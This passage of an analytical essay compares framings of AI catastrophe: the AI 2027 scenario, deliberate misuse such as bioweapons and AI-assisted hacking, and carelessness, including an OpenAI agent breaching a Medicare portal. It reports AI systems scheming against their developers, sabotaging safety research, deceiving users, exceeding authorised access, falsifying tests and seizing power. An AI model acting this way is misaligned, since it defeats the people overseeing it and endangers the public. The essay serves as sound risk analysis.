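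Agent-4 has also developed its own aims. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and, outside a few easily checked subjects, rewarded seeming honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 secretly sabotages safety research that might expose it. OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying signs but no proof, and somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of managers and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

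In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 wins over officials by giving excellent advice, and the United States and China, each afraid of the other, let their AIs build vast robot factories. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace deal and merge into one system that shares neither country's goals. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

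In the slowdown ending, two committee members vote differently, which reverses the 6–4 result. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in English that people can follow. The President makes the trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. People keep control of AI, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

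### What the authors thought would happen

Kokotajlo and Lifland began work on AI 2027 in early 2024. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and rewrote it, using about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. The hopeful ending took several more attempts. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they tried to write one in which people slow down for much longer than a few months, but couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic.

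The scenario was published with detailed forecasts. Those for computing power were largely used to generate its dates, but Lifland says the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and what would follow, came after the dates were chosen and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The authors have been fairly open about which parts they doubted.

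| What the race ending requires | What the authors have said about it |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding early in 2027 | 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later |
| AI goes from research engineer to beating everyone at everything within 2027 | Roughly their median guess, though it could be up to five times slower or faster |
| AI reasons in a form people can't read | With honest English reasoning, the story would be much more optimistic |
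| Agent-4 develops these particular aims | Perhaps 10% or 20% likely, as Lifland recalls |
| Misaligned AI kills everyone once it can | Lifland puts this below 50%; many of the authors were close to 50% |

Every added assumption makes the full sequence less likely, as the authors knew. They called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They tried to write what they thought most likely for the main developments, such as the timing and whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filled in details they expected to be wrong.

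Many readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about the worst that could happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a report "predicting dire outcomes", and the *New York Times* titled its interview with Kokotajlo *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Lifland thinks the name also made people focus on the year 2027 more than the team had expected.

Part of the confusion comes from the difference between the mode, which is the single most likely year, and the median, which is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The median falls later than the mode if there is a substantial chance of a long wait. According to a footnote to *AI 2027*, its authors' medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a 20% chance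 of things moving even faster.

So the timing was close to the middle of Kokotajlo's expectations, fast for most of the co-authors, and extreme for a forecaster who expects AGI around 2050. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI might well keep people alive because doing so would take so few resources, so he considers the race ending, in which humanity goes extinct, worse than the median outcome of an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares would find that ending unsurprising and consider the slowdown ending remarkably lucky.

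### How the dates and predictions have fared

For several months after publication, the authors moved their dates later. In July 2025, changes to their model made its median a year and a half later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI later moved from 2028 to 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded, then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

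The largest revision came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given under a 4% chance of such a large effect by then.

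All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. The story reaches this point in August of that year. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and progress at the low end would probably be behind the scenario. Within 19 months, the forecasts slipped by two years and then returned to roughly where they began, which shows that they are very sensitive to new evidence.

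The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 have held up reasonably well. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90% of what was predicted. They considered their early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Their largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, although they wondered whether their measure was poor.

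The authors graded their own work, but an outside check was also fairly favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. One of the graders reported in a comment at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

AI 2027 bases its chapters up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends and calls them much better grounded than what follows. Its good forecasts of revenue and coding ability are evidence that its authors understand the pace of AI progress. They give very little support to the claims that an AI like Agent-4 would plot against its makers, get away with it, and then kill everyone.

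### Criticisms and replies

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. One version of the model extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete and assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for all the doublings is

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*.

If the length of tasks AI can complete takes four months to double the first time, the assumed curve has AI completing tasks of any length within 40 months, whether it starts with tasks of an hour or a second. The curve's assumed shape therefore matters far more than what AI can do today, and few data points supported it.

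Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model in response, but he disagreed that such forecasting was of little value. He had never fully trusted the model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues saw "huge weaknesses" in extrapolating task lengths and were giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. But that measure relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that those employees overestimate it.

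Other critics object to sudden jumps in ability. *AI 2027* takes nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, although experiments take time and need scarce chips. Its authors reply that they allowed for this. In the scenario, Agent-4's 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people in September 2027, but they speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times because OpenBrain lacks the computing power for more experiments. The authors have since added the time needed to retrain models to their forecasts, which made very fast progress less likely. Lifland told Filan that his median estimate for the step from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with a substantial chance of ten or more.

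Yudkowsky and Soares think sudden jumps are realistic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they call their scenario an "especially slow and comprehensible" version of events and point to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb. But the Manhattan Project had employed many thousands of people for years before that morning, so the bomb was sudden only to outsiders. The example makes it reasonable to worry that AI models kept secret by companies could surprise the public, but it is weak evidence that a company's own staff would be surprised overnight.

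Another criticism of these scenarios is that they leave out how other people would adapt. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains extraordinary powers while other people's defences barely improve. By 2029 in the scenario, for example, the world has cures for most diseases, yet a virus kills nearly everyone a year later. The plot partly explains this, since the AI that would have to run the defences is also planning the attack. Buterin's objection applies more strongly to the earlier chapters, in which many countries and companies still have capable AI systems of their own.

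In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause and the White House puts officials on OpenBrain's committee. These efforts fail because of fear of losing to China and because few people know what the newest models can do. The scenario's authors consider Congress and the courts too slow, too divided and too deferential to the President to intervene. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* names some defences that could help in the Sable story, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and much better cybersecurity, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that governments will put enough of them in place. Governments do much more in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which describes how countries could delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland accepted Filan's description of it as "wishcasting" about government decisions.

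### The precedent of RCP8.5

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over the scenario RCP8.5. It was the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that researchers prepared for climate models around 2011, and it led to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. Its developers assumed rapid population growth, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range even among scenarios without climate policy. But many scientific papers and news reports called it "business as usual", which readers reasonably took to mean the future they should expect.

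In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year, arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it and that it was still useful for studying the period up to 2050. In 2021 the IPCC judged such high emissions unlikely but continued to use high-end scenarios, partly because they show what could happen if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected.

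RCP8.5's developers presented it as a near-extreme scenario, but readers came to treat it as a middle one. The reverse happened with *AI 2027*, which presented its timing as near the middle of the range but struck many readers as extreme. Climate researchers could at least compare RCP8.5 with three lower pathways from the same project. Both endings of *AI 2027* include superintelligence within a few years, so a reader who expects slower progress has no version to compare it with.

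Schwalm's defence also resembles the favourable grades for *AI 2027*. Emissions had matched the scenario for fifteen years, but that could not show whether the world would burn five times as much coal by 2100, which depended on future prices, policies and technologies.

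## How does the picture change when people misuse AI on purpose?

In the Sable story and in *AI 2027*, AI systems pursue aims that nobody meant to give them. A rogue-actor scenario doesn't need that failure, because the AI does what its user asks and the user wants to kill, rob or rule people.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives the usual argument for worrying about deliberate misuse. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and few people have had both. Somebody able to start a plague has probably trained for years and has a career to lose, while an angry loner who would like to start one seldom has the discipline to learn how. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei fears that a good enough AI tutor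 would give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

### Capable people and willing people

A simple model captures the argument:

*D* = *N* × *w*

Here *N* is the number of people capable of a catastrophic attack, *w* is the share of them who are willing to carry one out, and *D* is the expected number of dangerous people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they treat the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of such people.

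Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million people who are able to cause a catastrophe would also be willing to. Among 30,000 able people, the expected number willing would be 0.03. If AI increased the number of able people to 30 million, the expected number willing would be 30, and the chance of there being at least one would rise from about 3% to near certainty.

Nobody knows *w*, the share of capable people who are willing to attack. Counting Ivins as one willing person among 30,000 would make it about 33 in a million, but a single case is a poor basis for a rate, and anthrax, unlike a plague, is not contagious. The share could also change as the group grows. If long training filters out unstable people, as Amodei's argument suggests, those who gain the ability without it would be more dangerous on average. At ten per million, a group of 30 million capable people would include 300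 willing ones.

Amodei also considers an objection he thinks critics rarely raise: disturbed people may not want to use AI in this way. A biological attack could take months of patient work, might infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims. If this made newcomers a hundred times less likely to act, the 30 would fall to about 0.3, still ten times the starting number. Amodei replies that terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that a motive for such an attack only has to arise once. He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible.

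The model leaves out most of the obstacles a willing person would face in causing a disaster. The 30,000 people in the estimate already have access to equipment. AI can teach biology but can't supply a laboratory, so for that number to reach 30 million, equipment would also have to become much cheaper and more common. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen.

Attackers must also obtain materials, make the weapon work and avoid detection. If one in ten gets past each of these three obstacles, 30 dangerous people produce an expected 0.03 attacks. Without AI, the same obstacles would have reduced the original figure of 0.03 to 0.00003, so AI would still have made an attack a thousand times more likely. To cancel out the effect of AI, governments would have to make the obstacles harder to pass as the capable group grows.

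### Attack and defence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. As Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, much software is insecure because companies have more to gain from adding features than from fixing flaws. Hospitals and city halls also can't afford security staff to install updates and watch their networks day and night. AI could make both kinds of work cheap. Barak still expects some new attacks in the short run, because attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders.

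Barak is less sure about biology. Attackers need physical materials and have to produce and spread a weapon undetected, which helps explain why such attacks are very rare. But biological weapons depend on knowledge more than any other weapon of mass destruction, so AI could remove more of the difficulty. Barak expects that companies won't always be able to keep this knowledge from people, and sees restrictions on AI models as a way to "buy time" for better vaccines, protective equipment, outbreak detection and screening of DNA orders.

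Amodei is more pessimistic and expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology unless technology improves. A pathogen spreads on its own, whereas defenders have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that half of Europeans and a quarter of Americans had caught COVID-19's omicron variant within 100 days of scientists sequencing it. The pessimistic argument seems stronger for the next few years, because even a vaccine that AI designs overnight has to go through factories and clinics, while a company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day.

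The best evidence against Barak's optimism about cybersecurity comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents automatically revise its tools whenever security software recognised them. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders.

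Barak and Anthropic could both be right, since software may eventually have far fewer flaws, but the years before that may still go badly. Amodei also thinks cyber defence could keep up if people invest in it. But defenders may not have long to prepare for each new capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can monitor their use.

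### Lone actors, groups and states

Lone hackers are the clearest real example of AI making up for a lack of skill. Anthropic found individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. It separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that how well users coordinated the AI's work mattered more.

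Organised groups have more money and people, and AI lets them do more with both. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into one software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A group in northern Yemen used Anthropic's model Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to ask why. It already had rocket hardware and some expertise, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

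States already employ experts, so they mainly gain speed and cheap labour from AI. According to Anthropic, a single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to engineer a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs once needed many teams of analysts but now has one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

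Company reports show only part of the misuse. Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report, and no company can see what people do with models they run privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm AI caused.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a review published in November, rates the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud as strong and finds that recorded incidents are rising quickly. These crimes show that people will misuse AI when they can. They are much weaker evidence that someone will use it to kill millions, because mass murder lacks the profit motive that drives theft.

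News coverage can blur that difference. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". But the figure comes from a survey by Saeri and colleagues, whose definition of catastrophe is broad enough to include a very costly cyberattack that kills nobody.

### What current models add

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. Fully autonomous attacks were still limited because, as TechInformed reported, AI systems couldn't reliably carry out a long attack without human help.

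That judgement was soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two newer models had substantially exceeded that trend. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In the real attacks Anthropic described, people still chose the targets.

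The evidence on biology is less direct. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes tests in which non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. A beginner with a feasible plan is still far from having a weapon. Amodei took Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 to suggest that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Tripling the 0.03 in the simple model gives 0.09, which is still far below 30. But Amodei thinks newer models, without their safeguards, may be close to enabling a science graduate with no biology degree to make a bioweapon.

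Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, it could no longer give that assurance. This means tests can't rule out the danger, not that they have shown it exists.

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses. The users had evaded its regional restrictions, and several had links to state programmes. But they were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. None of them resembles the loner who becomes an expert with AI's help. If AI makes a biological attack more likely in the near future, it may do so first by speeding up the work of people who already have laboratories.

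Better evidence may be slow to arrive. The international report, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, explains that researchers risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties if they study how AI can help with weapons or publish their results. Governments also classify much of what they know about other states.

### Using AI to take or keep power

Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize power is probably substantially more worrying than terrorism. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could let a much smaller group control a country. Barak makes a similar point about democracies, where officials who receive an illegal order can resign or tell the press, but AI systems doing the same jobs would not. Hendrycks and colleagues add that dictatorships often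 fall when the dictator dies, and that AI could allow the regime to continue.

The simple model describes this danger poorly because a would-be dictator usually has skilled people but needs thousands of them to obey, and AI could replace the ones who refuse. The Chinese intelligence office that now does the work of many teams is a small, real example of a state needing fewer people, though nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government.

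Rogue-actor stories often leave out leaders who use AI to seize power from inside trusted institutions. Barak notes that the misuse scenarios in AI companies' safety frameworks often concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. One likely reason for the omission is that "rogue actor" suggests an outsider, not a president or a chief executive. A power grab can also happen gradually and partly within the law, so there may be no single attack to describe. And governments and AI companies, which produce many of these scenarios, would have to present themselves as possible threats.

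Amodei ranks AI companies fourth in his list of who might misuse AI, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. His main remedy is to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Chinese competitors of his company, Anthropic. His ranking may still be right, but this is a reason to want a second opinion. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin ranks war as the biggest threat and considers permanent worldwide totalitarianism fairly severe but unlikely, partly because totalitarian states are rare. Martin describes these ratings as initial intuitions.

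One proposed safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help with a power grab. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT declined to help somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, and one refusal is unlikely to stop an effort of that size. Barak doubts that refusals can be the main defence, because an AI working inside a secret agency may know too little to recognise a plot. He would rather give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI so they can monitor the government.

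Measures that protect against terrorists can also make a power grab easier, which complicates decisions about who should have access to the strongest models. Martin describes a future in which governments introduce surveillance that is necessary to stop people from building weapons with AI, then gradually use it for other purposes. If a terrorist is the only villain in a story, readers have little reason to ask who will control the surveillance afterwards.

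### Harm without a villain

AISI disclosed that during a routine test of AI agents' hacking abilities in 2026, some of the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. Nobody at the institute wanted to attack anyone, so *w* was zero and the risk model would have predicted no danger.

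Even stories about terrorists often depend on somebody else's mistake. In one by Hendrycks and colleagues, an extremist group has tried for years to engineer a deadly virus and failed. Then a biotechnology start-up shares a powerful AI model with approved researchers, and within weeks the full model leaks onto the internet. The extremists use it to make their virus, which kills millions. The story appears under "malicious use", although the attack also depended on the start-up losing control of its model.

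## What if the cause is carelessness rather than malice?

In an incompetence framing, either people or the AI itself may err. In 2019 a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed the signal used to train an early language model to produce outputs people preferred. Reviewers had given sexually explicit text their lowest ratings, so the model learned to produce little else. The researchers slept through the training run and discovered the problem afterwards. The error was theirs, because the model did very well at the task they had accidentally set.

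### Careless organisations

Hendrycks and colleagues, who call these dangers organizational risks, describe a research team that mistakes progress in general ability for progress in safety. For example, the team might conclude that a new model is safer because it follows instructions better, although it would also follow harmful instructions better. The team's work, which everyone involved may sincerely believe is safety research, makes more capable models arrive sooner and leaves less time to learn how to control them. Eventually the team releases a model that nobody can control.

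Industrial history has many examples of ordinary neglect. In 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Investigators found that the company had cut spending on maintenance and staff training as its profits fell. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this neglect partly to competitive pressure, but it would have been dangerous whatever its cause.

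In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a world that makes few preparations for powerful AI. Early systems misbehave visibly. An AI told to make money, for instance, breaks into other people's bank accounts. Developers penalise such behaviour and it seems to stop. But the penalty can teach an AI either not to steal or not to get caught, and the developers can't tell which. They keep selling the systems and giving them more responsibility, until the AIs are powerful enough to take control.

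A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* thought that some of the early problems had simple engineering solutions. If an AI might falsify its test results, a separate program could run the tests and record the real numbers. This would work against that form of cheating, but developers would have to anticipate and fix each form.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that care could always prevent disasters. He developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators understandably but wrongly thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply.

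According to Perrow, such accidents are likely when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't work out in time. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact, far too many to test. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, leaving people little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department rarely disables the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it might fail. Perrow called accidents "normal" because they follow from a system's design, not because they happen often.

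Chin applies the theory to AI using the example of a highly optimised supply chain, in which a minor disruption could spread until the whole chain collapses. How well the theory fits depends on what the AI does. An agent that drafts letters for somebody to check is loosely coupled to the world, while the agents in the blackout scenario are tightly coupled because a single update reaches the grids of a dozen countries before anyone can see its effects. Updating one country at a time would probably do more good than telling the supplier's engineers to be careful. Adding another automatic safeguard could do harm, since it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

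Other researchers have objected that some organisations operate complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Aircraft carriers are a common example. But their crews practise the same operations thousands of times, whereas an AI company may replace its best model every few months.

### Errors without a hidden goal

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model might follow the letter of its instructions and miss their purpose, or push so hard to finish a task that it breaks rules the user took for granted. Either way, the failure is related to the task, and the model isn't secretly pursuing an unrelated goal while pretending to work on it.

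If Barak is right, companies can use AI to monitor AI, because the models have no shared agenda that would lead them to collude. Suppose a monitor misses one failure in five. Three monitors whose mistakes are independent would all miss only one failure in 125, but three colluding monitors could let every failure through. Barak cites an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry as evidence that capable models don't necessarily scheme. The summary of the model's reasoning took up 125 pages, so it could carry out long plans. The example is modest evidence, since finding a proof gives a model little reason to deceive anyone.

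Bounded misalignment could still do enormous harm. Barak is concerned about companies using AI to develop the next AI, because the degree of misalignment is unlikely to stay constant across generations. If each generation were 10% more misaligned than the last, the twentieth successor would be nearly seven times as misaligned as the original, whereas with a 10% decrease each time it would be about an eighth as misaligned. Barak is optimistic that companies can reduce misalignment from one model to the next but doesn't assume they will.

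Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose two AI thermostats are meant to keep a room at 20°C. One always sets the temperature to 23°C, while the other sets it to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first thermostat's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

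The team tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

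The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

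Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result will probably look more like an industrial accident than the pursuit of a stable goal. Combining several answers to the same question reduced the variance, but this is often impossible when an agent acts in the real world, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone.

The conclusion goes well beyond what the experiments show. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. It also ignores how much harm an error does, and one coherent plot could matter more than a thousand random slips. The main tasks had clear right answers, but Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. The tested models also date from 2025, and much that was hard for them is easy for their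 successors. If errors on easy tasks become more consistent as models improve, future systems may make consistent errors on tasks where these models were erratic.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal system that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got past the Medicare portal's protections and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

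OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

A writer who sees this as a case of AI out of control would begin with the agent's behaviour on 19 June. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a media release from the Prime Minister that described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites". This framing puts most of the blame on the AI and makes containment and testing the natural remedies. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and the government wants independent safety assessments of AI models. But "rogue" suggests that the agent had abandoned its assignment, when it had been asked about medical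 spending and took data from a medical statistics service.

The negligence version of the story begins earlier, when OpenAI gave an agent that lacked the usual safeguards access to live websites. The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, which it did by writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account, and acknowledged that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

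If the cause is carelessness, the company is to blame and the obvious remedy is punishment. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

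Whether OpenAI took reasonable steps depends partly on how foreseeable the breach was. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls it "a new kind of cyber incident", which makes the failure easier to excuse. But Aviv Nahum, who heads a security company, told Smalley and Greig that the "very traditional security lesson" from recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic is never to rely on a system to contain itself.

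The third version is about institutions, and much of it takes place in September. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and Services Australia did not confirm until 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then led a review of the government's response. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they didn't consider its wider implications early enough.

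In this version, several organisations share the blame and the remedies are mostly administrative. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. It also called for agencies to share information better, replace old technology and put fewer systems on the internet. Stories about a rogue agent or a negligent company tend to leave out the weakness in the portal itself.

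The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI sent its email. A reporting deadline for companies would therefore have shortened the delay much more than quicker work in Canberra. But even immediate reporting would have come too late to stop the agent, which was in the portal in the early hours of a single morning. Keeping the agent off live websites would have prevented the breach, and better security at the portal might have.

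### Whether ordinary diligence would be enough

The carelessness framing fits this and other recorded incidents fairly well. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described how OpenAI models had accessed Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, while trying to complete a test of their hacking ability. Like the Medicare agent, they went much too far in carrying out a task they had been given.

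Ordinary testing, monitoring and reporting would presumably not be enough to prevent every AI catastrophe, though a reader could easily conclude that they would. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research field devoted to preventing one hardly grows. This is a much weaker claim than that ordinary care will make AI safe. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* ranks possible catastrophes roughly by how embarrassing each failure would be. Basic precautions would presumably prevent the most embarrassing ones but not all of the others.

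People who expect more capable systems to deceive their developers also distrust the record of incidents, because a skilful deceiver leaves less evidence than a clumsy agent. If ten AI agents schemed against their developers and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of catching each, there would be about a 35% chance that the investigators caught none. Barak concedes that scheming may emerge as models become more capable and that it will become harder to test for. Barak therefore wants companies to monitor models throughout training, so they have a chance of catching scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it.

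Ordinary diligence could even contribute to the problem. The developers in Karnofsky's story notice misbehaviour and correct it, as a responsible company would, but their corrections may teach the AIs to hide it. *AI 2027* describes a similar mechanism, in which training rewards Agent-4 for seeming honest.

There is already some evidence of deliberate deception. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Smalley and Greig report, it tended to deceive users on purpose. Deceiving users is much less serious than plotting to take over, but it is hard to dismiss as a random slip. OpenAI found the problem before release, which supports the case for careful testing. The same tests would be less useful against a model that recognised them and behaved well until they ended.

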